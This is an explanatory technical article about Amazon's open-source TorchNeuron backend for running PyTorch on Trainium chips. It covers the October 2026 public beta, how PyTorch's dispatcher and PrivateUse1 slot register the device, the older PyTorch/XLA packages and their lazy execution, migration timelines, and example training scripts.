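# TorchNeuron: Amazon's open-source software for running PyTorch on Trainium chips

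## What Amazon released, and the ideas needed to follow it

TorchNeuron is open-source software from Amazon that lets PyTorch programs run on Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs and rents out through its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). PyTorch is a free framework, a large collection of ready-made functions that programmers call from the language Python to build and train AI models. According to Amazon's announcement, *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026), 85% of AI researchers and developers write their code in PyTorch.

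Trainium is an accelerator, a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Developers used to have to change their PyTorch code to move it from these GPUs to Trainium, and Amazon built TorchNeuron to remove that step. It is a PyTorch backend for Trainium, meaning software that carries out PyTorch's operations on that kind of chip. PyTorch already had backends for other hardware, including ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs.

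### The release

Amazon announced TorchNeuron on Monday 19 October 2026. On the same day AWS released version 2.33.0 of the Neuron SDK, its software development kit for its AI chips, and the release notes from AWS (2026) list TorchNeuron as one part of that version, "now in public beta". PyTorch's own blog carried a longer technical post, also dated the 19th. There Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchNeuron*, put the open-source launch and the start of the beta on the following day, 20 October, when PyTorch Conference North America opened in San Jose. Cheng (2026), in *Amazon open-sources TorchNeuron to bridge PyTorch, AWS Trainium*, likewise tied the start of the beta to the conference. (Reuters wrote that Amazon would announce the software at a developer conference on the Monday. Monday is right for the announcement, but the conference ran on Tuesday and Wednesday.)

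The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products, provided they keep its notices. The software is in public beta, which means that Amazon offers it to everyone but does not yet call it finished. A private beta, open only to selected users, began the previous December with an AWS (2025) release.

TorchNeuron runs on two kinds of rented server, Trn2 and Trn3, which hold the second and third generations of the Trainium chip. It does not run on the first generation or on Inferentia, Amazon's other line of AI chips. It works with PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14, on Python 3.12, 3.13 or 3.14. The AWS installation guide also requires Ubuntu 24.04, Ubuntu 26.04 or Amazon Linux 2023, and an AWS account with permission to start servers. The software is free, but a developer who follows the guide rents the chip from Amazon.

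Developers install TorchNeuron as a package called `torch-neuronx`, which comes in versions 2.13.3.0 and 2.14.3.0, one for each supported version of PyTorch. An older Amazon package has the same name, but AWS's overview of PyTorch support describes TorchNeuron as an entirely new backend. The older software supports PyTorch only up to version 2.9, so someone who installs `torch-neuronx` for PyTorch 2.9 gets the old software and still has to alter their code. AWS's documentation is slightly inconsistent about where the new line starts. *What is TorchNeuron?* counts everything before 2.14 as old, while the release notes and the installation guide both include 2.13. The release notes are probably the better guide, because they give an exact package number for 2.13.

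Little changed in the first weeks after the release. On 12 November AWS released a preview of a TorchNeuron-based plug-in for SGLang, a program that serves language models to users. In mid-November AWS still labelled TorchNeuron a public beta.

### "A single configuration change"

Amazon claimed that existing PyTorch code runs on Trainium "with a single configuration change and no rewrite". As evidence, Schultz described a demonstration in which Amazon's engineers ran the same training script on a conventional chip and on Trainium, changing only the setting that names the chip. The model "learned the same things at the same rate" on both. The matching learning curves are evidence that Trainium ran the script correctly, but they don't show how long each chip took or what each run cost.

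Amazon promised no rewrite in its title but "virtually no changes" in the subtitle, and one early customer, the voice-AI company Cartesia, had made "minimal changes" to its code. Woollacott (2026), in *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool*, also wrote of "minimal modification". In Simpson's example of an ordinary training program, the developer adds `.to('neuron')` to the line that creates the model, and a comment beside it reads "the only change". If the program also compiles the model for speed, it needs one more line to name the Neuron backend. Code that already uses PyTorch's device-neutral commands needs neither addition to find the chip. Real programs may need more changes, depending on what else they contain.

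In a story on the release, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Amazon Says Its AI Chips Will Work With Popular Coding Language* (2026), Reuters described Amazon as "seeking to erode the advantage that underpins Nvidia's dominance" in AI computing. That advantage is software. Nvidia held an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the market for chips that train large language models, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A rival needs more than a cheaper or faster chip to win that business, because customers also have to get years of working code to run on the new chip and check that it still gives the right answers. Schultz made the same argument from Amazon's side, saying that for many companies, and startups especially, engineering time costs more than the chips do. Schultz reasoned that if developers could change chips "without penalty", chipmakers would have to compete for them.

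Some of Amazon's largest users had less need of this because they had the engineering talent to program an unfamiliar chip by hand. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, described Amazon's earlier software effort as aimed at Amazon's own model-hosting service, Bedrock, and at the AI company Anthropic, which runs its own serving software on Trainium with low-level code written specially for the chip. SemiAnalysis saw the PyTorch backend as the first phase of a plan to reach everybody else. Jana van Greunen, who directs PyTorch engineering at Meta, also welcomed the backend, saying in Simpson's post that developers "should have a consistent experience across hardware platforms".

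PyTorch is a framework used from the Python language. *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026) describes it correctly, but the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle calls it "a language called PyTorch", and Woollacott's article similarly refers to "the PyTorch AI coding language". The difference matters because it is what makes running existing PyTorch programs on Trainium feasible. A PyTorch program is mostly a list of calls to PyTorch's functions, and what happens inside those functions can change completely, including which chip does the work, without any change to the program's text.

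### One multiplication, from Python to the chip

A very small program is enough to show the parts involved. It multiplies two tables of numbers on a Trainium chip:

```python
import torch

device = "neuron"     # on an Nvidia GPU this would be "cuda"
x = torch.tensor([[1., 2.], [3., 4.]], device=device)
w = torch.tensor([[5., 6.], [7., 8.]], device=device)
y = x @ w
print(y)              # [[19., 22.], [43., 50.]]
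```

Here `x`, `w` and `y` are tensors. A tensor is a block of numbers arranged in rows and columns, or in more than two dimensions. PyTorch uses tensors to represent almost everything in a model, including text, images, and the model's adjustable numbers, which are called weights. `x` is the input, `w` holds the weights, and `@` stands for matrix multiplication. The top-left number in `y` comes from multiplying the first row of `x` by the first column of `w`, pair by pair, and adding the products, which gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The other three entries come from the other pairings of a row with a column.

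That takes eight multiplications in all, which any processor can do instantly. But the number of multiplications grows with the cube of the tables' size. Two tables with 4,096 rows and columns each need about 69 billion by this method, and a large model computes many products of about that size for each piece of text. The entries of `y` don't depend on each other, so they can be computed at the same time. An accelerator does this with many more multiplying circuits than an ordinary processor has.

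When Python reaches the line `y = x @ w`, it calls PyTorch to do the multiplication. PyTorch treats the multiplication as an operator, which is one basic operation on tensors. Programmers build models by combining operators, and PyTorch's core set of them is called ATen. A part of PyTorch called the dispatcher looks up which device holds the data and passes the operator to that device's backend. Conference slides from AWS (2026) list `neuron` among these devices, next to `cuda`, the name for Nvidia's GPUs.

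The steps so far don't depend on the make of the chip, but nearly everything after them does, because a chip can only run instructions in its own format. A kernel is the low-level program that carries out an operator on a particular chip, and every backend needs a way to get kernels for its hardware. For a matrix multiplication on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch normally calls a kernel from a library that Nvidia's engineers have already written and tuned.

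TorchNeuron obtains its version differently, as AWS explains in *What is TorchNeuron?* It first translates the operator into StableHLO, a standard intermediate language for tensor programs that isn't tied to any one chip. It then passes the result to the Neuron compiler, a program that translates code into a form closer to what the hardware runs. The compiler determines how to use Trainium's circuits and memory, and produces a file in the NEFF format, which the chip can execute. The Neuron runtime loads this file and runs it on one of the chip's compute units, called NeuronCores. The four numbers of `y` stay in the accelerator's memory, and TorchNeuron copies them to the server's ordinary memory only when the program calls `print`.

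Compiling this calculation for four numbers takes far longer than running it. Compilation makes more sense for a model that repeats the same operations many thousands of times, because TorchNeuron keeps the compiled file and reuses it for tensors of the same shape.

The Neuron SDK includes the compiler, the runtime, the chip's driver and tools for finding slow code, and TorchNeuron is the part that connects them to PyTorch. The SDK also supports JAX, a rival framework to PyTorch, and lets specialists write kernels by hand in a language called NKI. The chips come from Annapurna Labs, a firm founded in Israel that Amazon bought in 2015, according to TRT World's *Amazon bets on Texas and custom Trainium chips to challenge Nvidia* (2026).

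Nvidia's counterpart to the Neuron SDK is CUDA, which includes the platform for programming Nvidia's GPUs and the libraries and tools built around it. In the short program above, CUDA would appear only as the word `"cuda"` in one line, which is the line Amazon means when it refers to a single configuration change. Larger programs can depend on CUDA in more places, for example through handwritten kernels for an Nvidia chip.

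### Training and inference

The example shows inference, in which a model with fixed weights takes in numbers and computes an answer. A chatbot runs inference each time somebody asks it a question. Training is the earlier stage that finds good weights, and a backend has to do more to support it.

Suppose the top-left entry of `y` should have been 20 instead of 19, and the other three were right. Training measures the error with a single number, the loss. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, it is 0.5 here. Calculus then gives the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each weight. If t is the table of correct answers and xᵀ is x with its rows and columns swapped, the gradient is xᵀ(y − t), or [[−1, 0], [−2, 0]]. Subtracting a hundredth of the gradient from the weights changes the left-hand column of `w` from 5 and 7 to 5.01 and 7.02. The top-left answer rises to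 19.05. The entry below it, which was already correct, moves from 43 to 43.11, but the loss still falls to about 0.457. Training repeats small updates like this a huge number of times, over a huge number of examples.

Computing the gradient takes a matrix multiplication. In a model with many layers, a second multiplication carries the error back to the previous layer, so each multiplication at inference becomes roughly three during training. Developers call `loss.backward()`, as in Simpson's sample program, and PyTorch works out the extra operators and sends them to the backend by the same route as before. A backend used for training must therefore be able to run the backward pass as well as the forward pass.

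Despite its name, Trainium can both train models and run them, and AWS supplies the same TorchNeuron package for both. Schultz presented this as a selling point because a company could use the same chips to answer its users' requests during busy hours and to train models when demand drops.

In either job, the developer still writes `y = x @ w`, whichever chip runs it. How does a PyTorch program written for Nvidia GPUs run unchanged on a chip that can't execute any of their instructions? And if it does, how much does that reduce developers' dependence on Nvidia?

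## Why PyTorch code had to be altered for Trainium before

Amazon had supported PyTorch since 2019, but its two packages before TorchNeuron had to compile a long stretch of a program before the chip could start running it. PyTorch normally issues one operation at a time, so developers had to alter their code to suit these packages.

### Three packages and two names

AWS released the first package, `torch-neuron`, in December 2019, together with its first Inferentia chip. The developer passes a trained model and a sample input to `torch.neuron.trace`, which traces the model by recording the operations it performs. The compiler then turns the whole sequence into a NEFF file before the model receives any user requests. This suits an image classifier or a small language model that does the same arithmetic for every input. AWS built the package only for inference, not training.

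The second package, `torch-neuronx`, followed in October 2022 for Inferentia2 and the first Trainium chip. It could train models as well as run them. Amazon built it on PyTorch/XLA, which engineers at Google and Facebook had developed to run PyTorch on Google's TPU AI chips. (Google has since begun to move away from PyTorch/XLA too.) XLA (Accelerated Linear Algebra) is a compiler for tensor programs. In PyTorch, a Trainium chip now appeared as a device called `xla`.

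TorchNeuron, the third, drops PyTorch/XLA and registers Trainium with PyTorch directly through PrivateUse1, a slot PyTorch reserves for outside hardware. AWS kept the old package name, `torch-neuronx`, so a developer who finds a tutorial or bug report about it can't tell from the name whether it covers TorchNeuron or its predecessor.

For a while, Amazon's documentation made the old and new software harder to tell apart. AWS's *PyTorch Support on Neuron* first described TorchNeuron as a new package that "includes the torch-neuronx library". A later version listed "TorchNeuron Native" and "PyTorch NeuronX (torch-neuronx)" as separate products. It also listed TorchNeuron Native as running on Inferentia, which the public beta does not support. The device name is a more reliable way to distinguish them, since code for the old software puts its tensors on `xla` and code for the new software puts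 them on `neuron`.

### Recording first, running later

Most of the trouble with the second package came from lazy execution, the technique behind PyTorch/XLA. Şuhan, Libenzi and colleagues (2021), in *LazyTensor*, built it on a simple observation. A program can't tell when an operation actually ran until it looks at the result, so the software can put the work off and give the compiler a long sequence to optimize at once. One step of training then goes like this:

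1. Python reaches a line such as `y = x @ w`. PyTorch/XLA multiplies nothing. It adds the multiplication to a graph, which is a record of the operations and of which results feed into which, and gives Python a placeholder for `y` that has a shape but no numbers.
2. The next lines extend the graph with the loss, the backward pass and the update of the weights. A Python loop that goes round twice leaves two copies of its contents in the graph.
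3. Python reaches a step marker, `xm.mark_step()`. PyTorch/XLA closes the graph and checks whether it has already compiled an identical one for tensors of the same shapes.
4. If it hasn't, the compiler builds an executable from the graph, which is slow.
5. The chip runs the executable and the placeholders receive their numbers. The next step begins with an empty graph.

According to PyTorch (2022), good performance requires a program to "compile once and execute often". Training usually meets this condition because a run repeats the same step many thousands of times, and only the first few have to be compiled.

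Şuhan and colleagues wrote that their design keeps up the "illusion of eager execution". PyTorch normally uses eager execution, issuing each operation as soon as Python reaches it. Under their design, ordinary Python still works and the program should compute the same results, but it doesn't behave like eager execution in its speed or when a developer wants to look inside it as it runs.

`print(loss)` needs an actual number, so it forces PyTorch/XLA to compile and run everything recorded up to that line. AWS's *Developer Guide for Training with PyTorch NeuronX* advised developers to wrap such prints in `xm.add_step_closure()` to avoid the extra compilations. Debugging is also difficult, because a developer who pauses the program partway through a step finds placeholders instead of values. Asking for a value splits the graph in a new place, so the chip no longer runs the program the developer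 wanted to inspect.

Code that branches on its data has a similar problem. If a program contains `if x[0] == 2:`, Python can't choose a branch until `x[0]` has been computed, so PyTorch/XLA has to stop recording and run the operations recorded so far. Each branch then produces its own graph. PyTorch's *Troubleshooting recompilations* gives an example in which a program computes `y`, sets `x = y + 2`, tests `x`, and then either adds 1 to `y` or subtracts 1 from it. This makes three graphs to compile, one to compute `x` and one for each branch. The branch graphs also have to compute `y` again, because the first graph returned only `x`.

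PyTorch/XLA also split the graph when it reached an operator it could not translate for the compiler. It ran the operations it had recorded, copied the results to the server's CPU, ran the untranslated operator there and started recording again.

The unexpected recompilations came from changes in tensor shapes. XLA compiles for fixed shapes, so a batch of sentences 50 words long and a batch 51 words long need separate compilations, although an Nvidia GPU running ordinary PyTorch code handles both without recompiling. Developers could pad their sentences to a few standard lengths, but other cases were harder to spot. `torch.nonzero`, which lists the positions of the non-zero entries in a tensor, returns a result whose length depends on the data. In an example from PyTorch, a program records its losses by appending each new one to a tensor. The tensor grows by one entry at every step, so a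 run of 100 steps compiles 100 times instead of once, and a step that recompiles can take ten times as long or more. Nothing in the code looks wrong, and PyTorch conceded that recompilation is "hard to understand and debug" for an ordinary Python user.

TorchNeuron still compiles whenever it encounters a new shape, but in eager mode it compiles a single operator rather than the whole training step.

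### One training loop, written twice

Here is an ordinary PyTorch loop that trains a model on several Nvidia GPUs, with one copy of the program (a "worker") for each GPU. The model `Net`, the error measure `loss_fn` and the data `loader` are defined elsewhere in the program.

```python
import os, torch
import torch.distributed as dist
from torch.nn.parallel import DistributedDataParallel as DDP

dist.init_process_group("nccl")
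device = "cuda:" + os.environ["LOCAL_RANK"]
model = DDP(Net().to(device))
optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.01)

for x, t in loader:
    x, t = x.to(device), t.to(device)
    loss = loss_fn(model(x), t)
    print(loss.item())
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

And here is the same loop for Trainium under PyTorch/XLA, following AWS's guide:

```python
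import os, torch
import torch.distributed as dist
import torch_xla.core.xla_model as xm      # ADDED
import torch_xla.distributed.xla_backend   # ADDED

# REMOVED: the DDP import
dist.init_process_group("xla")             # CHANGED
device = "xla"                             # CHANGED
torch.manual_seed(0)                       # ADDED
model = Net().to(device)                   # CHANGED: no DDP
optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.01)

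for x, t in loader:
    x, t = x.to(device), t.to(device)
    loss = loss_fn(model(x), t)
    loss.backward()
    xm.optimizer_step(optimizer)           # CHANGED
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    xm.mark_step()                         # ADDED
    print(loss.item())                     # MOVED to after the marker
```

Eight of the fourteen lines in the first version are unchanged. Four were edited, one was moved, one was deleted, and four new lines were added. The model's mathematics is the same in both versions.

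Several of the changes are needed because the code no longer uses Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), PyTorch's standard wrapper for training on several chips. Each chip gets a full copy of the model and a share of the data, and DDP averages the gradients so that the copies stay identical. Without DDP, the developer has to call `xm.optimizer_step`, which synchronizes the gradients before updating the weights, and give every worker the same random seed so that they all start from the same weights.

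The `print` line would also run in its old place, but it would split each step into two graphs. A faster version would use `MpDeviceLoader`, a data loader that places the step marker automatically and prepares the next batch while the chip is busy.

Developers also had to save models with `xm.save` instead of PyTorch's own function. AWS's *PyTorch Neuron (torch-neuronx) release notes* (2025) warned that `xm.save` could corrupt other tensors unless the program called `xm.mark_step()` first. A separate bug produced wrong data when a program split a two-dimensional tensor along its second dimension. Developers had to know the workarounds for both problems.

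PyTorch/XLA 2.7 also removed two functions that count the workers and identify the current one, so people who had already adapted their code had to adapt it again. Amazon still recommended both functions in its training guide in March 2026.

Developers could keep one script for both kinds of chip by putting the XLA lines behind a switch, and AWS showed how to do this. But developers then had to maintain the switch and test the script with each setting.

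### What the old package still lacked in 2025

In June 2025, more than two and a half years after `torch-neuronx` came out, AWS still listed three things the package did not support. The first was `torch.compile`, PyTorch's tool for compiling a whole model. The second was DDP and FSDP. FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel) divides the weights among the chips so that they can train a model too large for any one of them. The third was GSPMD, an XLA feature that automatically splits a program across many chips. The notes had carried the same list since December 2024. Even for PyTorch 2.9, the last version on PyTorch/XLA, AWS's *Introducing PyTorch 2.9 Support* deferred `torch.compile` support to the future.

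Amazon had its own libraries for dividing a model among chips, called NeuronX Distributed (NxD), so I don't think this list means that large models were out of reach.

 But a team that used them had tied its training code to Amazon's chips, and would have to rewrite it to train anywhere else.

TorchNeuron supports `torch.compile`, DDP and FSDP, so the first loop above can keep its DDP wrapper and needs no step marker.

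### The changeover

Amazon announced TorchNeuron on 2 December 2025 at re:Invent, its yearly cloud conference. Developers had to ask their AWS account team for access. Two weeks later, AWS (2025) said PyTorch 2.9 would be the last version it supported through PyTorch/XLA and promised the new backend with PyTorch 2.10.

That date slipped four times. In December AWS expected to deliver PyTorch 2.10 support in Neuron 2.28, the next release. By the time 2.28 came out, AWS had moved it to 2.29 in *Announcing end of support for NxDT and NxD Core Training APIs* (2026). It then moved it to 2.30 in *Announcing maintenance mode for NxDT and NxD Core Training APIs*. In May 2026 AWS planned the release for Neuron 2.31, with PyTorch 2.12. The public beta arrived in October with Neuron 2.33, for PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14.

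Amazon withdrew support for training through PyTorch/XLA without waiting for TorchNeuron to leave private beta. AWS's *Neuron no longer supports PyTorch/XLA for training starting with Neuron 2.30* (2026), dated 20 May, told customers to move to TorchNeuron. For almost five months, developers without an invitation to the beta had no supported way to train a PyTorch model on Trainium with the current Neuron release. AWS's *All Posts* advised existing users of the NxD training libraries to stay on Neuron 2.28 and PyTorch 2.9 until they were ready to move.

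Next, Neuron 2.34 will end support on Trn2 and Trn3 for the NxD inference libraries, inference through PyTorch/XLA, and the PyTorch/XLA option in Amazon's plug-in for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. AWS gave no date for 2.34, but the last seven Neuron releases came six to ten weeks apart, which would put 2.34 around December 2026.

So anyone with PyTorch/XLA code on Trn2 or Trn3 must now migrate or stay on an old release. For a simple training script, migrating mostly means deleting the lines marked above and going back to ordinary PyTorch. Teams that built on NxD have more to do because they must replace Amazon's libraries with PyTorch's standard tools. For inference, AWS directs users to the vLLM plug-in or to `torch.compile` with TorchNeuron.

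TorchNeuron doesn't run on Trn1 or Inf2, the servers that hold the first Trainium chip and Inferentia2, so their users can't migrate to it without changing hardware. They can still run inference through PyTorch/XLA, but AWS has frozen that software at PyTorch 2.9 and will fix only critical bugs and security problems, according to *Torch/XLA support for Inference on Inf2 and Trn1 instances* (2026). Those who rely on the NxD inference library have to stay on Neuron 2.28, the last release in which it supports their chips. For training, Amazon has withdrawn PyTorch/XLA support, and TorchNeuron requires Trn2 or later. A team with training code for Trn1 can keep it on an old release that Amazon no longer maintains, or rent newer chips and remove the XLA calls.

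## How Trainium is registered as a PyTorch device

TorchNeuron adds Trainium to the tables where PyTorch's dispatcher looks up the code for each operation, so PyTorch accepts `neuron` as a device name. The dispatcher handles a Trainium chip the same way as an Nvidia GPU.

### How the dispatcher finds the code

PyTorch's dispatcher runs an operator's GPU code if the data is on a GPU and its CPU code if the data is on the CPU. In *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher* (ezyang, 2020), Edward Yang, a PyTorch developer who blogs as ezyang, wrote that at first glance it is "a glorified if statement". But PyTorch may also have to record the operation for the backward pass or lower the precision of its inputs. Code that handled every combination inside every operator would soon become unmanageable.

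PyTorch gives each operator a table of functions, with entries for different dispatch keys. Some keys stand for hardware, such as `CPU` and `CUDA`. Others stand for a service that any hardware may need, such as autograd, PyTorch's system for computing gradients. Together, the tables form a grid with a row for every operator and a column for every key. A chipmaker adds its chip to PyTorch mainly by filling in a column.

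Every tensor carries a set of keys, which depends on the device that holds it. For each call, the dispatcher works out the active keys by a rule given in Orenstein (2026), *How Does the Dispatcher Work?*:

active keys = (keys on the input tensors ∪ keys switched on) − keys switched off

PyTorch ranks the keys, and the dispatcher runs the function for the highest-ranked active one. For example, entering a `torch.autocast` block switches on a key that makes PyTorch use lower-precision numbers for the operations that tolerate them. PyTorch switches a key off while that key's function is running, so the function can send the operation back to the dispatcher without starting an endless loop.

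In the earlier example, `y = x @ w`, both `x` and `w` are on the `neuron` device. If the program is training `w`, PyTorch will need a gradient for it.

1. Python calls `matmul`, PyTorch's general multiplication. For two-dimensional tensors this normally comes down to the core operator `mm`.
2. The dispatcher reads the keys on `x` and `w`. They include `PrivateUse1`, the internal name of the slot that Trainium occupies, and `AutogradPrivateUse1`, which ranks higher.
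3. The dispatcher therefore runs the autograd function for `mm`, which comes with PyTorch. It saves `x` and prepares a record of how to compute the gradient. Then it switches autograd off and sends `mm` back to the dispatcher.
4. `PrivateUse1` is now the highest active key, so the dispatcher calls the function that TorchNeuron put in that cell of the grid.
5. TorchNeuron compiles the multiplication if it has to and queues it on the chip. The result, `y`, is another `neuron` tensor, and the next operation on it takes the same route.

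Amazon has to add little for the backward pass here. When the program calls `loss.backward()`, PyTorch goes through the saved records in reverse order. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to `y`, the gradient for the weights is xᵀG, and the gradient for the input, where an earlier layer needs it, is Gwᵀ. Both are matrix multiplications of `neuron` tensors, so PyTorch calls `mm` again and the dispatcher finds the same Amazon function. In the earlier example, G was y − t, and xᵀG was [[−1, 0], [−2, 0]], the gradient used to update the weights.

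Some operators, such as convolution, have a separate operator for their backward pass, and the chipmaker has to supply that as well. A chipmaker can also replace PyTorch's gradient code for an operator by registering its own function under `AutogradPrivateUse1`.

A line such as `torch.ones(2, 2, device="neuron")` creates a tensor without taking any as input, so the dispatcher has no tensor keys to read. For these operators PyTorch has a special key, `BackendSelect`, whose function reads the `device` argument and dispatches to the matching column. This is how the word `"neuron"` in a program first takes effect. For later operations on the new tensor, the dispatcher reads the tensor's own keys.

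### What a chipmaker has to supply

Trainium's key, `PrivateUse1`, was one of three spare keys that PyTorch offered chipmakers for prototypes before version 2.0. A chipmaker whose prototype worked could then apply for a permanent key of its own, as PyTorch's *Facilitating New Backend Integration by PrivateUse1* (2023) explains. This became impractical as more chipmakers arrived, because every new key required changes to many of PyTorch's files, and a tensor's key set is a 64-bit number with limited room. PyTorch began to recommend that newcomers keep using `PrivateUse1`, and in version 2.1 it added much of the support that the key had lacked.

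Only one backend can use PyTorch's `PrivateUse1` slot at a time, so a program can't use TorchNeuron alongside another company's backend that uses the same slot. This rarely matters, because few servers contain both Trainium and another chip that relies on `PrivateUse1`.

A chipmaker fills a cell of the grid with a few lines of C++. For `mm` they would look like this, where `neuron_mm` is an invented name for Amazon's function:

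```cpp
TORCH_LIBRARY_IMPL(aten, PrivateUse1, m) {
  m.impl("mm", TORCH_FN(neuron_mm));
}
```

A chipmaker can also register one function to handle every operator it hasn't implemented, typically by running the operator on the server's CPU. To check the operators it has implemented, Amazon runs PyTorch's own operator tests on the forward and backward passes and publishes the results with each release.

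Operators alone aren't enough, because PyTorch also has to manage the chip. These are the main parts a backend supplies:

| Part | What it does | Where a program needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator implementations | Carry out the arithmetic | `x @ w` |
| Memory allocator | Reserves and frees memory on the chip | `x.to("neuron")` |
| Streams and events | A stream is a queue of operations that run in order; an event marks a point in it | Copying the next batch while the chip computes |
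| Random-number generator | Produces repeatable random numbers on the chip | `torch.manual_seed(0)` |
| Device guard | Switches to the chip that holds the data, then switches back | A tensor on `neuron:1` |
| Saving and loading functions | Preserve any extra information the backend attaches to tensors | `torch.save(...)` |

PyTorch's core reaches several of these parts through hooks, which are functions that PyTorch names and the chipmaker writes. PyTorch's *Accelerator Hooks* (2025) traces one of them, using an example backend called OpenReg. The user sets a random seed with `torch.openreg.manual_seed(42)`. The backend's Python code finds the current chip and requests that chip's default generator from PyTorch's core. Because the device type is `PrivateUse1`, the core calls the chipmaker's `getDefaultGenerator` hook, which returns a generator the chipmaker wrote. The backend then sets that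 generator's seed to 42.

PyTorch lists seven hooks as high priority and seven more as optional. The optional hooks include those that report whether a chip is available and how many chips there are. PyTorch's core can run without them, but ordinary training scripts often check both, so a backend meant to run existing code unchanged needs them in practice.

### The name "neuron" and the missing import line

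By default, a user would have to write `device="privateuse1"`. A backend can rename the slot with a single call, which for Trainium is `torch.utils.rename_privateuse1_backend("neuron")`. The key inside PyTorch keeps its old name. A backend can also attach its own module to PyTorch for chip-specific functions, similar to `torch.cuda` for Nvidia chips.

All this registration code has to run before the program creates its first `neuron` tensor. PyTorch 2.5 introduced autoloading, which runs the code without the developer having to add `import torch_neuronx` to the program. Ji describes the mechanism in *Autoloading Out-of-Tree Extension*. It uses entry points, a standard Python feature that lets packages discover other installed packages. When a program runs `import torch`, PyTorch looks for installed packages with an entry point in the group `torch.backends`, loads them and calls the function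 specified in each entry point. On a Trainium server, this loads TorchNeuron. Developers import `torch_neuronx` themselves only to use Amazon's own functions, such as the one that registers handwritten kernels.

With autoloading, a faulty backend causes an error at `import torch`, before the program has used the chip. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_DEVICE_BACKEND_AUTOLOAD=0` turns autoloading off.

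Registration also depends on installing the right package. The `torch-neuronx` package on PyPI, the public index Python developers normally install from, is an empty placeholder with installation instructions, according to 박's (2026) summary for Korean PyTorch users, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개*. The working package is on Amazon's own index, so the install command has to include that index's address.

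### Who keeps up with new versions of PyTorch

Amazon maintains TorchNeuron "out of tree", meaning outside PyTorch's main code. Support for CPUs and for Nvidia, Apple and Intel GPUs is "in tree", or part of that code. Now that autoloading exists, the difference hardly affects a user's script, but it determines who maintains the support for each device.

When PyTorch's developers change an internal interface, they can update and test the in-tree backends in the same change, but an out-of-tree backend may stop working. In a post on PyTorch's developer forum, *Pytorch Out of tree backend updates/changes question*, the developer of a backend for OpenCL, a system for programming GPUs, described trying to move it to PyTorch 2.4. One memory allocator function needed a new definition, and after that fix, a test that only created a tensor of ones still failed. PyTorch's guide for new backends says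 they take "a lot of development and maintenance" from the people who add them.

Chipmakers accept this burden because they can release when they like, without waiting for PyTorch's volunteers and staff to review their code. PyTorch's *Accelerator Integration* lists this advantage near the top of its case for working out of tree. The guide also says that new PyTorch features will support these backends automatically, but that can only be partly true, because a new feature may use an operator that the chipmaker hasn't written yet.

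A team that wants to use a newer version of PyTorch on Trainium has to wait for Amazon to release a matching package. The delays before the public beta suggest that the wait could be long, although building a backend for the first time is a bigger job than updating one. Since the code is open, a customer with engineers who know PyTorch's internals could also attempt the update itself.

### Code that works with any accelerator

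Even with Trainium registered, a program that names `cuda` still looks for an Nvidia GPU. A program can instead use PyTorch's `torch.accelerator` functions, which work on whichever accelerator the server has. For example, `torch.accelerator.current_accelerator()` returns the device `neuron` on a Trainium server and `cuda` on an Nvidia server. Other functions count the chips, select one, wait for it to finish or measure its memory use, according to PyTorch's *torch.accelerator*. PyTorch passes each call to the chip's backend.

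This interface is fairly new, and much existing code predates it. *PyTorch Enhancements for Accelerator Abstraction*, an article by AnkurNeog of Intel from around the time of PyTorch 2.5, described `torch.cuda.is_available()` as the de facto way to check for any accelerator. PyTorch's own tests and examples also named Nvidia's devices directly. The original proposal for `torch.accelerator` covered only in-tree devices, which would have excluded Trainium, but PyTorch's core now treats `PrivateUse1` as an accelerator too.

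### One training script in three styles

The number of edits a program needs therefore depends on how its code refers to the GPU. Here is a short training script for one chip, written with `torch.accelerator`. As before, `Net`, `loss_fn` and `loader` are defined elsewhere.

```python
import torch

torch.manual_seed(0)
device = torch.accelerator.current_accelerator(check_available=True)
model = Net().to(device)
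optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.01)

for x, t in loader:
    x, t = x.to(device), t.to(device)
    with torch.autocast(device.type, dtype=torch.bfloat16):
        loss = loss_fn(model(x), t)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
print(loss.item())
```

This script needs no edits to move from an Nvidia GPU to Trainium. The argument `check_available=True` makes PyTorch check that the chip is present, and the function returns `None` if it isn't.

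Many authors instead write the device's name once, at the top, and use the variable everywhere else. Only one line differs from the script above:

```python
device = torch.device("cuda")      # before
device = torch.device("neuron")    # after: 1 edit
```

This is the program that fits Amazon's phrase "a single configuration change" exactly. A common variant is easier to get wrong:

```python
device = torch.device("cuda" if torch.cuda.is_available() else "cpu")
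```

A line that selects an Nvidia GPU if there is one and the CPU otherwise also needs just one edit, but a developer who forgets it gets no error. A Trainium server has no Nvidia GPU, so the script trains slowly on the CPU while the rented Trainium chip sits idle.

In the third style, the author has written for Nvidia throughout. The comments give a replacement for each call:

```python
import torch

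torch.manual_seed(0)
assert torch.cuda.is_available()      # torch.accelerator.is_available()
torch.cuda.set_device(0)              # torch.accelerator.set_device_index(0)
model = Net().cuda()                  # Net().to(device)
optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.01)

for x, t in loader:
    x, t = x.cuda(), t.cuda()         # x.to(device), t.to(device)
    with torch.autocast("cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16):    # device.type
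        loss = loss_fn(model(x), t)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
print(loss.item())
```

These seven edits to the fourteen-line script consist of six replacements, on five lines, and a new line that defines `device`. A large research codebase might need hundreds of such replacements across dozens of files, but they are mechanical and the developer makes them only once. The edited script runs on both GPUs and Trainium, whereas the old XLA edits added calls that an ordinary GPU program didn't need.

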